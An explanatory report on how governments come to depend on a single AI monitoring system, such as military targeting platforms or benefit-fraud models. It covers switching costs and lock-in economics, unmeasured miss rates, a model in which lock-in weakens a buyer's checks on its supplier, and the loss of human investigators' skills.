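# Government dependence on a single AI monitoring system and how it is assessed

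## What it means to depend on one AI monitoring system

An AI monitoring system is software that analyses a stream of data and flags what officials should look at or act on. London's Metropolitan Police use one to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one to pick out suspicious requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network scans the world's news for signs of disease outbreaks, and the US military's Maven Smart System marks possible targets in satellite and drone video.

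*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. A monitoring system could belong to any of these types. The type matters for dependence because staff can read a list of hand-coded rules and, with some effort, apply it themselves, but they can't do that with a model whose workings even experts find opaque.

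The system produces alerts, which are reasons to look at a case, not findings about it. In *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, the Department for Work and Pensions announced that banks would start flagging some claimants' accounts and added that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing".

An agency *relies* on a system when it routinely uses the output in its work. It *depends* on the system when it can't end that reliance in an acceptable time and at an acceptable cost. What counts as acceptable is a judgement that varies by task. A benefits office can probably manage for a month without fraud alerts, but an air-defence unit can't manage for an hour without radar. The *switching cost* is the total money, time and lost output involved in changing to another system or supplier. *Lock-in* is dependence that arises because this cost is too high.

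The European Commission's *Against lock-in* (2013) defines lock-in more narrowly, as when a public authority can't easily change provider at the end of a contract because other providers lack essential information about the system. Missing information is one of several causes of high switching costs. Retraining staff also costs money, even when the new supplier has full documentation.

### Supplier, system and skill

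"The agency depends on its AI" can mean that it depends on a company, on a particular piece of software, or on someone else for a skill it no longer has in-house. An agency can have one of these dependencies without the others, and fixing one may not fix the rest.

Dependence on the supplier is the most familiar kind. The company that hosts and updates a system can raise its price, drop a feature, forbid a use or go out of business. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) applies this to armed forces, where a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal can change what commanders can do in practice. The problem also arises in everyday government. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in British local government, described councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", in a market with few specialist providers. Such a council lacks an *exit option*, which is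 a way to leave a supplier that it has both the legal right and the practical means to use.

An agency that owns its monitoring system's code outright can still depend on the system, because its case files, forms and payment software may all rely on data in the format that system produces. The European Commission cites a 2011 survey of 244 procuring authorities in which at least 40% thought it too costly to change their existing IT, because they would also have to change many other systems that used its data. A quarter feared a lack of *portability*, the ability to move data, settings and workflows to another system in usable form, and thought their information would not transfer at all. The survey covered government IT in general and predates current AI products, so it shows that this kind of dependence is old and common but doesn't measure how common it is among AI monitoring systems.

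An agency can also become dependent through *skill loss*, or deskilling, which is the decline of an ability that staff no longer practise because a system does the work. An agency that changes supplier every two years has little or no lock-in, but it may still be unable to work without *some* system because nobody there remembers how to find a suspicious claim unaided. Many agencies also never had the separate skill of judging the software. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) notes that governments buy most of their AI from private vendors, and that corporate secrecy and a shortage of technical expertise make it hard for them to understand what they have bought.

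### The layers beneath a system

A monitoring system is built from several layers, often from different companies, though its users see one product. Maven is a good example because much about it is public. The entries on Maven below come from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Layer | In Maven | What a change involves |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 179 sources feeding US Central Command's version in 2024 | Reconnecting every source, each with its own format |
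| Model | Computer-vision models that label objects; a language model that answers analysts' questions | Retesting, and rewriting the prompts and workflows that suited the old model |
| Analysis platform | Palantir's software, where users see the map, compare options and order strikes | Moving records and procedures, and teaching everyone a new tool |
| Cloud and network | Classified networks, on which few outside models can run | New security approvals |
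| Trained staff | More than 20,000 users by May 2025 | Time, and lost output while people learn |

An agency can replace one layer of an AI system and still depend on another. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 moving its classified work off the language model Claude, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, but it kept Maven, the platform underneath, and increased its commitment to it. In March the deputy defence secretary wrote that Maven would become a "program of record", a status that brings stable long-term funding, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*.

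The layers are also hard to separate. Palantir had used Claude to build a number of Maven's prompts and workflows, so replacing it meant rebuilding parts of the platform, according to one source in CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*.

Building the software in-house moves the dependence to a lower layer. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), which covers companies, not public bodies, argues that a firm writing its own software with AI tools trades lock-in to an application vendor for lock-in to the providers of models and cloud computing. It rates the new dependence as milder because several providers offer similar services and the code stays portable. That reasoning seems unlikely to hold for an agency on a classified network with only a handful of approved models.

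Layers also hide *concentration*, the degree to which many functions or agencies depend on few suppliers. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) points out that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon have all built Claude into products that the US government uses widely. An agency with contracts at all three could therefore depend on a single model despite having three suppliers.

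### What the system fails to flag

Everything so far applies to payroll software as well, but what a monitoring system misses is harder to notice. When payroll software fails, thousands of people notice on payday. When a monitoring system misses something, there is no alert, no case file and usually no complaint, because an overlooked fraudster will not protest as a wrongly flagged claimant may well do.

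A hypothetical benefits office, for example, receives 2,000 alerts a day from a single fraud-detection system. Before it installed the system, it had 40 investigators, who found their own cases.

Suppose that 500 of one day's alerts turn out to be fraud. The office can then work out the system's *precision*, the share of alerts that are right:

precision = 500 / 2,000 = 25%

The office would most like to know the system's *recall*, the share of all frauds that it flagged. If the system flagged 500 of 600 fraudulent claims that day, its recall is 83%, which is very good. If there were 5,000 fraudulent claims, its recall is 10%, and it missed the other 90%. The office's own records would be the same in both cases.

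The records will also tend to make the system look more accurate than it is. Investigators follow up the system's alerts, so the office's list of known frauds gradually becomes a list of what the system flagged. If the supplier trains the next version on that list, the new version will miss the same kinds of fraud as the old one, and its hit rate may even rise.

An office can check the system independently by picking unflagged claims at random and investigating them as thoroughly as flagged ones. If one unflagged claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing no fraud, so a useful estimate needs many thousands of investigations, nearly all of which find nothing. The work is dull and expensive, which is why a busy office might skip it.

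The DWP does part of this. Each year it samples five or six benefits to estimate total fraud and error, and the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025 26* (2026) puts the coverage at 91% of benefit spending for that year. But these totals cover whole benefits and don't measure how much fraud a single model misses. For advance requests, where the fraud model is used, the department had no formal programme of random enquiries as of February 2026 and inferred the level of fraud from wider statistics, according to a summary of its letter to MPs by Beyond the Vote (2026). The resulting estimate of fraud still getting through in 2024–25 runs from nothing to £60 million. The top of that range is more than twelve times what the model saved over three years, which was less than £5 million, from around 7,000 requests that it identified and staff then rejected, as Civil Service World reported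 in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

A comparison group helps less than one might hope. Government Transformation, in *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*, relays the claim that the model is three times as effective at identifying high-risk claims as manual sampling. If that sample was random, and if the figure means that flagged requests are three times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in general, some arithmetic follows:

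recall = 3 × (share of all requests that the model flags)

If a model is three times better than chance at detecting fraud and flags 5% of requests, it would catch 15% of the fraud and miss the other 85%.

Human reviewers don't close this gap, because they see only the cases the system flags. They are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it, or to miss what the system did not flag. Agencies want an *audit right*, a legal or contractual power to inspect a system and test it independently of its supplier, because the supplier's own figures are a poor substitute for such a test.

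The difficulty varies with what the system monitors. A missed outbreak becomes obvious once hospital beds fill, but benefit fraud can stay hidden permanently. When it does, the agency can't tell how well its system works or what it would lose by giving it up.

### Switching off and doing without

The director of the hypothetical office can presumably switch off the fraud system today, since no law forbids it and the contract allows it. But claims will still arrive, and somebody will have to decide which ones to review.

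*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual analysis of much larger dangers, argues that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper gives no data on how often this happens, but the distinction between having authority over a system and being able to do without it doesn't depend on such data. An agency may have the legal power to stop using a monitoring system even if its staff couldn't do their work without it.

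*Substitutability* is how quickly and how fully another system or a human team could take over the monitoring system's function. Before the system arrived, the office's 40 experienced investigators chose their own cases, so the fair comparison is between the fraud they would find that way and the fraud that the system and its users find. The 40 could not have properly worked through 2,000 alerts a day, which would come to 50 each, or a little under ten minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. How well a human team could take over now depends on whether the 40 are still employed, and whether those who remain have done anything except clear alerts for five years. It also depends on whether the office has a *fallback procedure*, a prepared way of doing the work when the system is unavailable or can't be trusted, and whether anybody has rehearsed it.

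### Why agencies rely on these systems anyway

Mostly because the volume of data leaves them little choice. The US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public health-insurance programmes, has a fraud unit of roughly 500 people responsible for 4 to 5 million claims a day, according to FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now*. That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims per person per day. The unit runs about 250 models daily to decide where its people should look, and its acting director says it recovered about $14 for every dollar it spent in 2024. (That is the agency's own figure, and it covers the whole anti-fraud effort.)

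In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Results in war may differ from those in exercises, but even a much smaller saving in staff would be hard for any commander to turn down.

Nobody at Medicare ever read 5 million claims a day by hand, so that part of the software's work displaced no human skill. The Iraq-war cell, however, had 2,000 people, and an army that now trains only 20 for the job will have trouble finding the rest.

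Reliance on a single system is reasonable when the gain is large, when someone independently checks for what the system misses, and when the agency could work without the system for as long as it would take to replace it. Unfortunately, the systems that bring the largest gains are often the hardest to stop using, because both effects come from the agency reorganising its work around them.

### Kinds of evidence

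No single type of study can establish whether a particular agency has crossed from reliance into dependence. Economic models and models of skill loss derive consequences from assumptions. They can explain why a cheap first contract might lead to an expensive exit, but not how many agencies are in that position. In experiments, researchers give people automated advice, some of it wrong, and count how often they accept it. The measured effect is credible because the researchers decide who gets the advice, but a session may last only an afternoon and the participants may never have worked in a public agency.

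Field studies follow working professionals after automation arrives, so they are the natural place to look for skill loss. Applying findings from hospitals or cockpits to a benefits office requires a further argument that they carry over. Case reports describe what happened when an agency tried to leave a supplier or a system broke down. They help explain how these problems happen but are poor evidence of how often, since journalists write about the departures that turn into disputes. Audits give the most direct view of public agencies because auditors can demand their contracts and records. But if an agency never sampled the cases its system did not flag, its records will not contain a miss rate.

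## Economic theory of lock-in and oversight

Economists have studied lock-in since the 1980s, mostly in markets such as banking, air travel and computing. They asked why a supplier would sell cheaply to a new customer and how much it could later charge that customer. In 2026 two researchers extended the idea from prices to oversight, with a model in which a buyer that can't easily leave its supplier checks the supplier's work less.

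### A low price, then a high one

Products that are interchangeable before purchase can become quite different to a buyer who has chosen one. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) gives three reasons: the buyer has learnt to use one product, changing involves transaction costs, and sellers sometimes add artificial costs, such as repeat-purchase discounts that the buyer loses by switching. Each seller then has some monopoly power over its own customers. Because that power is profitable, sellers compete hard for market share early on.

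*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the field, gives the simplest model of lock-in. The model has two periods, two identical suppliers and one buyer, who wants one unit in each period. A unit costs c1 to supply in the first period and c2 in the second, and changing supplier costs the buyer s. Neither supplier can commit in the first period to a price for the second.

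It's easiest to start at the end. In the second period the rival will go as low as c2, but the buyer would have to pay s on top of that to move. The incumbent can therefore charge just under

second price = c2 + s

That leaves a profit of s, which both suppliers can see coming. In the first period they undercut each other until they have given all of it away:

first price = c1 − s

The two prices add up to c1 + c2, which is what the buyer would have paid if switching were free. So in this model, lock-in changes when the buyer pays but not the total amount.

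Farrell and Klemperer regard that as a best case. A very low first price may attract customers who leave as soon as it rises, so suppliers may spend the money on marketing instead, which doesn't benefit buyers. Buyers who look ahead can also weaken early competition. Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, showed that they are wary of a supplier with a large market share because they expect it to charge more later, so a price cut wins fewer of them. On balance, Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them.

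The timing probably matters more to a public agency than to the buyer in the model, because the official who signs the cheap first contract gets credit for the saving and may have moved on before the renewal. The deals that gave US federal agencies access to AI models for one dollar are an extreme example of a low first price.

### What an incumbent can charge

Suppose an agency's contract for a monitoring system is up for renewal. A rival offers an equivalent system for 10 million a year over five years, and switching to it would cost 15 million.

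cost of leaving = 5 × 10 + 15 = 65 million

highest renewal price = 65 / 5 = 13 million a year

At any price below 13 million a year, the agency saves money by staying, even though it may be paying nearly 30% more than the rival charges for the same service. This ceiling falls as the contract gets longer, because the agency would pay the 15 million only once. It is 25 million for a one-year contract and 11.5 million a year for a ten-year contract.

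The agency does not necessarily lose another 15 million at every renewal. Biglaiser, Crémer and Dobos analysed an incumbent that faces a new competitor in every period, and found that when all customers have the same switching cost, the incumbent earns no more over many periods than it would in one. Suppose that the 10 million a year in the example is also the cost of supplying the service. A rival that expects to collect the 15 million premium at the next renewal can bid 15 million below cost at this one, or 7 million a year. The incumbent then has to lower its price to 10 million a year to keep the customer, so it collects the premium only once over the two contracts.

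This argument holds only if there is a well-funded rival that is confident it will still have the customer in five years. A system on a classified network may have no such rival.

Other agencies can also make it harder to leave a supplier. Farrell and Klemperer describe "collective switching costs", which arise when users value a product partly because others use it. If ten police forces exchange alerts through one supplier's platform, a force that leaves on its own loses the exchange. All ten may stay even if they would be better off with another supplier, because none wants to leave first.

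Much of the evidence on public buyers comes from purchases of mainframe computers. Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, tried to predict which of the five largest vendors a US federal office would choose in the 1970s, based on the machines it already had. Incumbents tended to win again, but compatibility between the old and new machines mattered as much as incumbency. IBM seemed to lose federal customers unusually often. Greenstein traced much of this to offices with very old IBM machines, which had few compatible upgrades. Offices that could upgrade to a compatible IBM machine stayed with IBM about as often as other vendors' customers stayed with theirs.

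Greenstein also pointed out that nobody can observe lock-in directly in such data. An office that renews with the same vendor may be trapped or may simply like the product. A long run of renewals is therefore weak evidence of dependence on an AI supplier.

The 13 million ceiling also assumes that the agency asks a rival for a price, which agencies don't always do. Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, studied why federal offices sometimes bought mainframes without a competition. The value of the purchase and the amount of competition among vendors were important, and long experience with the incumbent also had an influence. Without a rival's bid, an incumbent may be able to charge as much as the agency thinks the system is worth.

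### Whether to count switching costs when comparing bids

Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, showed that the government could save money by not adding switching costs, such as the 15 million here, to a rival's bid, even though the agency would have to pay them if it switched. In the late 1970s, many federal computer users complained that the General Services Administration (GSA), which supervised large purchases, was leaving these costs out.

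If the agency commits to taking the lowest bid and ignoring the cost of moving, the incumbent can no longer charge 13 million and has to bid below 10 million. If its own costs are below that, it will do so, and the agency keeps its supplier and saves up to 15 million over the contract. If the incumbent has higher costs than its rival, it loses the bid and the agency pays 15 million to move to a supplier that may be only slightly cheaper.

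The best policy can lie between these two. In one of Cabral and Greenstein's illustrations, one supplier has a cost of 1.0 and the other 1.1, half of all offices are tied to each, and switching costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The government does best by counting 21.5% of the switching cost. Their formulas imply the following average cost per office:

| Share of switching cost counted | Average cost to the government |
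|---|---|
| All of it | 1.55 |
| None of it | 1.35 |
| 21.5% | 1.21 |

These numbers assume that the two suppliers' products are equally good and that everyone knows everyone's costs, and neither is likely to be true of AI monitoring systems. The argument about threats still applies. The policy lowers prices only if the incumbent believes that the agency would really switch suppliers. The GSA could make that believable because it, rather than the agency, chose the winner. An office that chooses for itself will be tempted to stay with the incumbent once it has seen the bids.

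### Needs that nobody wrote into the contract

An agency can at least see a renewal coming. It has less protection against needs that arise in the middle of a contract.

The economist Oliver Williamson used the phrase "fundamental transformation" for the change that occurs once a buyer chooses among several bidders offering similar terms. The winner then has an advantage over the others because it owns or controls assets that are specific to this buyer. With a monitoring system, these might include the connections to the agency's databases and the alert thresholds that engineers have tuned to its cases. Klotz's *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* summarises Williamson's conclusion that specialised investments expose whoever makes them to *hold-up*, in which the other side demands better terms because the investment is worth little anywhere else.

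A contract that covered every eventuality would prevent hold-up, but nobody can write one, so economists call real contracts *incomplete*. Suppose a benefits office finds, two years into a contract, that claimants have started submitting documents forged with image generators, and it wants the system to detect them. The new feature is worth 4 million to the office and would cost the incumbent 500,000 to build, while a rival could offer it only by replacing the whole system. The incumbent can ask for anything up to 4 million. If the two sides split the gain evenly, the price is 2.25 million. If the office had thought of the feature at the start, when several suppliers wanted the contract, it might have paid little more than 500,000.

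Monitoring systems seem especially prone to this because what they watch keeps changing, whereas a payroll system's work is more stable. For example, fraudsters try new methods and armies change their camouflage.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used the theory of incomplete contracts to compare public and private provision, with prisons as their main case. A private contractor that controls the facility keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs, even when the cuts lower quality in ways the contract doesn't mention. To get paid for an improvement, though, it has to bargain with the government, so it expects only part of the gain. It therefore has too much incentive to cut costs and too little to improve quality. Public employees have weak incentives to do either. The case for a private contractor is weakest where cutting costs does a lot of damage to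 aspects of quality that nobody can specify in advance.

Applying this to software is an inference, but a fairly direct one. The most important quality of a fraud-detection system is the share of fraud it catches, which most offices can't measure. A supplier could save money by retraining its model less often, and the office would still see much the same stream of alerts.

A long fixed-price contract doesn't stop a supplier from exploiting a locked-in buyer when quality is hard to specify. Farrell and Klemperer note that suppliers can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as easily as through high prices. They cite a 1989 paper by Farrell and Shapiro in which price commitments can do more harm than good.

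The buyer can also hold up the seller. A company that has built a targeting system for one country's army may have nobody else to sell it to, and the army can then press for a lower price. Farrell and Klemperer also point out that the two sides can sometimes deal with hold-up by expecting it and compensating the likely victim at the start. A low first price might be such compensation.

### A model in which lock-in weakens oversight

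In the theory so far, an agency knows that it is overpaying or getting poor service but can do little about it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, argue that lock-in also makes the buyer scrutinize the vendor less closely. They draw on earlier work on switching costs, including a 1988 paper by Farrell and Shapiro, which they sum up as "invest then harvest". In their own model, the vendor harvests by doing weaker safety work.

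A high switching cost makes the buyer's threat to leave less credible. Evidence that the system does harm is then less useful to the buyer, so the buyer does fewer checks and finds less of it. The regulator can punish only harm it has evidence of, so the supplier expects fewer penalties and does less to prevent harm.

The buyer in the model can be any organisation that uses an AI system, including a public agency. Burnat and Davidson call the buyer's effort "monitoring", but "checking" is less ambiguous here because the AI system may itself do another kind of monitoring.

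The supplier first chooses how open to make its system to inspection (*auditability*, t) and how much to do to prevent harm (*mitigation*, e). The agency sees both choices, decides whether to adopt the system, and then chooses how much to check it (m). Harm may then occur, and evidence of it may emerge.

If the agency adopts the system, the supplier gets

supplier's payoff = B − cost of auditability − cost of mitigation − λF × q × (p + Δ)

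where B is the benefit of having the customer, λF is the scale of the penalty, q is the probability of harm and p is the probability that evidence emerges. Δ is the extra exposure that comes from an independent auditor, who doesn't need the supplier's permission to look. The agency gets

agency's payoff = V − I − cost of checking − κ × q × (1 − p × δ/(1 + s))

where V is the value of the system, I is the cost of installing it and κ is how heavily harm falls on the agency. The important term is δ/(1 + s), the *effective recourse*. It is the share of its loss that the agency can recover when it has evidence. An agency with no switching cost recovers the share δ. If δ is 1, a switching cost of s = 1 cuts the recoverable share to a half, and s = 9 cuts it to a tenth. (s is an index here, so these are not millions.)

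Burnat and Davidson then choose specific functions. The probability of harm starts at θ and falls one for one with mitigation, so q = θ − e, with a minimum of zero. The probability of evidence is p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), which rises with both openness and checking, but at a diminishing rate. Costs rise with the square of effort.

The agency keeps checking until a little more effort would cost as much as the extra recovery it brings. A higher s reduces the recovery, so the agency stops sooner.

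The agency adopts the system only if its auditability, t, meets a minimum set by procurement rules. Auditability above that minimum costs the supplier money and makes penalties more likely, so the supplier provides exactly the minimum. Its paperwork looks the same whether it does a lot of mitigation or very little.

The supplier decides how much to mitigate by weighing the cost against the penalties it would avoid. Mitigation also leaves the agency with less harm to find, so the agency checks less, which gives the supplier a further reason to mitigate. Even so, the supplier may mitigate less than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this outcome *proxy compliance*, in which the supplier meets the visible requirement but underinvests in preventing harm.

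In the worked example, θ is 0.6, the procurement floor is 0.2, and all other parameters except s and Δ are 1. The best level of mitigation for society is then 0.6, which removes all harm.

| Setting | s | Δ | Checking (m) | Mitigation (e) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

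Anyone with a calculator can check the result for high lock-in. With s = 9 and Δ = 0, the model comes down to two equations:

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + m)

m = (0.6 − e) / 10 × exp(−0.2 − m)

The 10 is 1 + s. Setting m = 0 in the equation for e gives e = 0.181. Substituting both numbers into the right-hand side of the equation for m gives m = 0.034. That value gives a new e, which gives a new m, and so on. After a few rounds the values settle at m = 0.030 and e = 0.228. Expected harm is 0.6 − 0.228 = 0.372, which matches the table.

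The audit alone can bring expected harm to zero, without the portability that the table combines with it. If Δ is 1 and s stays at 9, expected harm is still zero. Burnat and Davidson show that in this example an audit strength of about 0.42 is enough at *any* level of lock-in. Portability alone is not enough, since solving the equations with s = 0 and no audit gives an expected harm of 0.21. Without an audit, an agency that could leave its supplier for free would therefore still face more than half the expected harm that a badly locked-in one does.

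Burnat and Davidson add two other remedies, mandatory incident reports and liability tied directly to harm. Both raise the supplier's expected penalty and, unlike the audit, don't rely on the agency to investigate. Mandatory reporting would add very little if suppliers mostly ignored it.

### How far to trust the model

Burnat and Davidson chose the parameters for illustration and did not measure them. They present the directions of the effects as hypotheses, list indicators that could test them, and make no claim about the sizes. Within the model, the directions are fairly robust because they follow from its algebra, but the sizes can change a lot.

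For public agencies, indifference to harm may be as big a problem as lock-in. Setting κ to 1 means that the agency feels the harm fully, but when a benefits office wrongly flags an honest claimant, most of the harm falls on the claimant, so a realistic κ might be much lower. The agency's decision about checking depends on κ and δ/(1 + s) only through their product. An agency that feels a tenth of the harm and has no switching cost therefore checks exactly as little as one that feels all of it and has a switching cost of 9, and expected harm is 0.37 in both cases. If κ is 0.1, portability hardly helps, since cutting s from 9 to 1 lowers expected harm only from 0.41 to 0.39.

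A more basic objection is that the model's only reward for checking is recourse against the supplier. Real agencies also check because the law requires it, because auditors and courts may ask, or because they want to correct their own decisions. An office that finds its system misses forged documents can tell staff to check documents by hand, even if it recovers nothing from the supplier. An agency that expects to be stuck with a system for ten years might even check it more carefully, since it will have to live with the faults for longer. If motives like these dominate, the link from lock-in to weaker checking could disappear or reverse. Burnat and Davidson don't model these motives, and data would be needed to tell how much they matter.

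The agency in the model also sees how much mitigation the supplier has done before it decides how much to check. Real agencies usually don't know this, and many check partly to find out. The model is therefore a poor guide when the agency doesn't know how bad its system is.

The game has only one supplier and is played once, so it leaves out the supplier's reputation with other customers. A company that hopes to sell to twenty more agencies has a reason to behave well with the first. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge this, and add that repeated dealings could also entrench compliance for show. The benefit B is also fixed, so the supplier can't exploit a locked-in agency by charging more, whereas in Farrell and Klemperer's model it does. In practice, a supplier could both raise prices and comply only for show.

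The strong result for audits depends on Δ being independent. If the supplier pays the auditor, picks the data or controls what the auditor may publish, the audit adds little to Δ, as Burnat and Davidson acknowledge. The threshold of 0.42 does not help judge a real audit because Δ has no natural unit, so an inspector could not tell whether a given audit scores 0.1 or 0.5.

Another odd result of combining portability and audit is that the agency stops checking altogether, since there is no harm left to find. This has no downside in the model, but a real agency that left all checking to an outside auditor could lose the people who know how to do it, and would need them if the auditor's funding ran out.

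### Whether AI makes switching cheaper

All of these arguments assume a high switching cost, which AI coding tools might lower. If a small team with such tools can rebuild a monitoring system in a few weeks, the agency's threat to leave becomes credible again. An incumbent that believes the threat will cut its price even if the agency stays. An index of software company shares fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026, which *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* attributes to investors' fears that companies would write their own software.

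Klotz thinks the fear is overdone for most kinds of software. He expects a large shift towards in-house development for simple internal tools and custom features, but little for regulated or mission-critical systems. Fraud detection and military targeting look much more like the latter. By a common estimate, running, maintaining and updating a system accounts for 60–80% of its lifetime cost. Klotz also finds AI tools weak at replacing old systems with undocumented connections, and at following rules that experienced staff know but have never written down. He was judging the tools of early 2026, and such tools have improved quickly, so this obstacle may not last. Legal responsibility for a system that fails is likely to remain an obstacle for longer, since the agency would bear it however good the code was.

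In the pricing example, suppose that the 15 million consists of 6 million for software and connections, 4 million for moving records, and 5 million for retraining staff and running both systems side by side. If AI tools cut the software part by 80%, the total falls to 10.2 million and the incumbent's price ceiling drops from 13 million to about 12 million a year. This reduction is useful, but most of the switching cost remains. In Burnat and Davidson's example, cutting s by a third, from 9 to 6, lowers expected harm only from 0.37 to 0.36.

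Suppliers have the same tools, and Klotz expects them to add AI features that make it harder for customers to switch, such as assistants that adapt to each customer's way of working.

An agency that wrote its own software would still depend on the provider of its AI model. Klotz considers this dependence the milder one, but notes that an outside provider can see the source code and internal rules that pass through its model. A fraud office's rules would be useful to fraudsters. The office could run an open model on its own computers, though Klotz says this usually gives weaker results.

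An agency also needs people who can direct the tools and judge what they produce. In Klotz's account, building isn't a real option below a minimum level of in-house skill, however cheap it becomes. An organisation that buys everything never develops that skill. The agencies that would gain most from cheaper switching may therefore be least able to take advantage of it.

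## Theory of skill loss and human fallback

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can leave staff unable to do the work themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, sum up the irony that as a system becomes able to do more, its operators' skills and grasp of the situation decline, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

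Routine cases are usually the easiest to automate, but they are also the ones operators practise on. Operators still have to take over when the system fails and handle the cases it can't, which tend to be harder than the ones they used to see every day. Improving the system makes this worse, because operators step in less often and the cases left to them are likely to be harder.

An investigator in the hypothetical benefits office might once have read dozens of ordinary claims a week. Most were honest, and reading them taught her what an honest claim looks like, so she could notice the odd ones. Now the system picks her cases, and she sees only claims that look suspicious. If the system fails, she has to find fraud among thousands of ordinary claims after years of not reading them.

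### Individual and institutional loss

A fraud investigator who has to work without the system may do badly because she has lost the skill, hasn't kept up with recent kinds of fraud, or has got used to deferring to the system. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) treats these as different problems. The remedies presumably differ too, because a briefing can bring her knowledge up to date in days, but a lost skill may take months of practice to return. Fraud investigation is nearly all cognitive, and the paper cites a 1998 review which found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

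Poor performance without the system doesn't prove skill loss either. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that people do worse without a useful tool even when using it has done them no harm. The right comparison is between an investigator's unaided performance now and what it would be if she had never used the system.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI for a task from the start may not develop the basic abilities they would need to take over. Staff who join after the monitoring system is introduced could be in this position, and a refresher course won't help those who never learned the skill.

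Suppose that 15% of the office's 40 investigators leave each year and nobody replaces them. After five years, 40 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 18 remain. If those who stay also lose 10% of their skill a year (another made-up rate), they can do the work of about 10 of the original investigators.

| Years since installation | Original investigators left | Equivalent in fully practised investigators | Newcomers, if the office fills every vacancy |
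|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 34 | 31 | 6 |
| 3 | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| 5 | 18 | 10 | 22 |

If the office fills its vacancies, it will still have 40 investigators after five years, but 22 of them may never have found a case without the system.

An office can also lose knowledge and resources that no single employee holds. Experienced investigators know which documents people tend to forge, and much of this knowledge is unwritten. Trainers lose their posts when there are no trainees. Manuals for the old procedures go out of date because nobody uses them. Cost-benefit analyses of automation usually omit these losses, though Gan and Gan cite a 2026 proposal by de la Chica Rodriguez and colleagues to put a price on lost unwritten knowledge before automating a role.

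The ability to specify and judge a replacement system is especially important, because a government that loses it becomes locked in to the system it has. Someone has to write the test cases for a new supplier and recognise a wrong answer. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) argues that a checklist can't make up for missing expertise, just as a flight checklist helps a trained pilot fly more safely but doesn't enable a passenger to fly the plane.

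Headcounts can hide a shortage in one crucial role. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 32%. A benefits office could similarly have plenty of investigators but only one person who understands how to set the alert thresholds.

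### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan turn Bainbridge's argument into a model of an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. Staff draw on baseline evidence that an untrained person could use, on their own skill (K) and on the checker (G). In the units of their numerical example,

share of errors detected = Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

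Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, and 1.645 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%. When the checker is down, G is zero.

Skill changes over time:

next period's K = 0.85 × K + new practice and training

Practice is expensive because people do the work more slowly than the AI. The organisation chooses how much practice to pay for, and tries to minimise the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. It bears all the harm itself and foresees the skill loss. The checker is down 20% of the time, in spells averaging about eight periods.

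| Checker's evidence (G) | Skill kept (K) | Routine work kept for practice | Detected, checker working | Detected as a breakdown starts | Detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker keeps almost no skill. According to the formula, one more unit of skill would raise its detection rate by only 0.2 percentage points while the checker works, but by about 16 points when the checker breaks down. Since the checker works most of the time, the extra skill isn't worth keeping.

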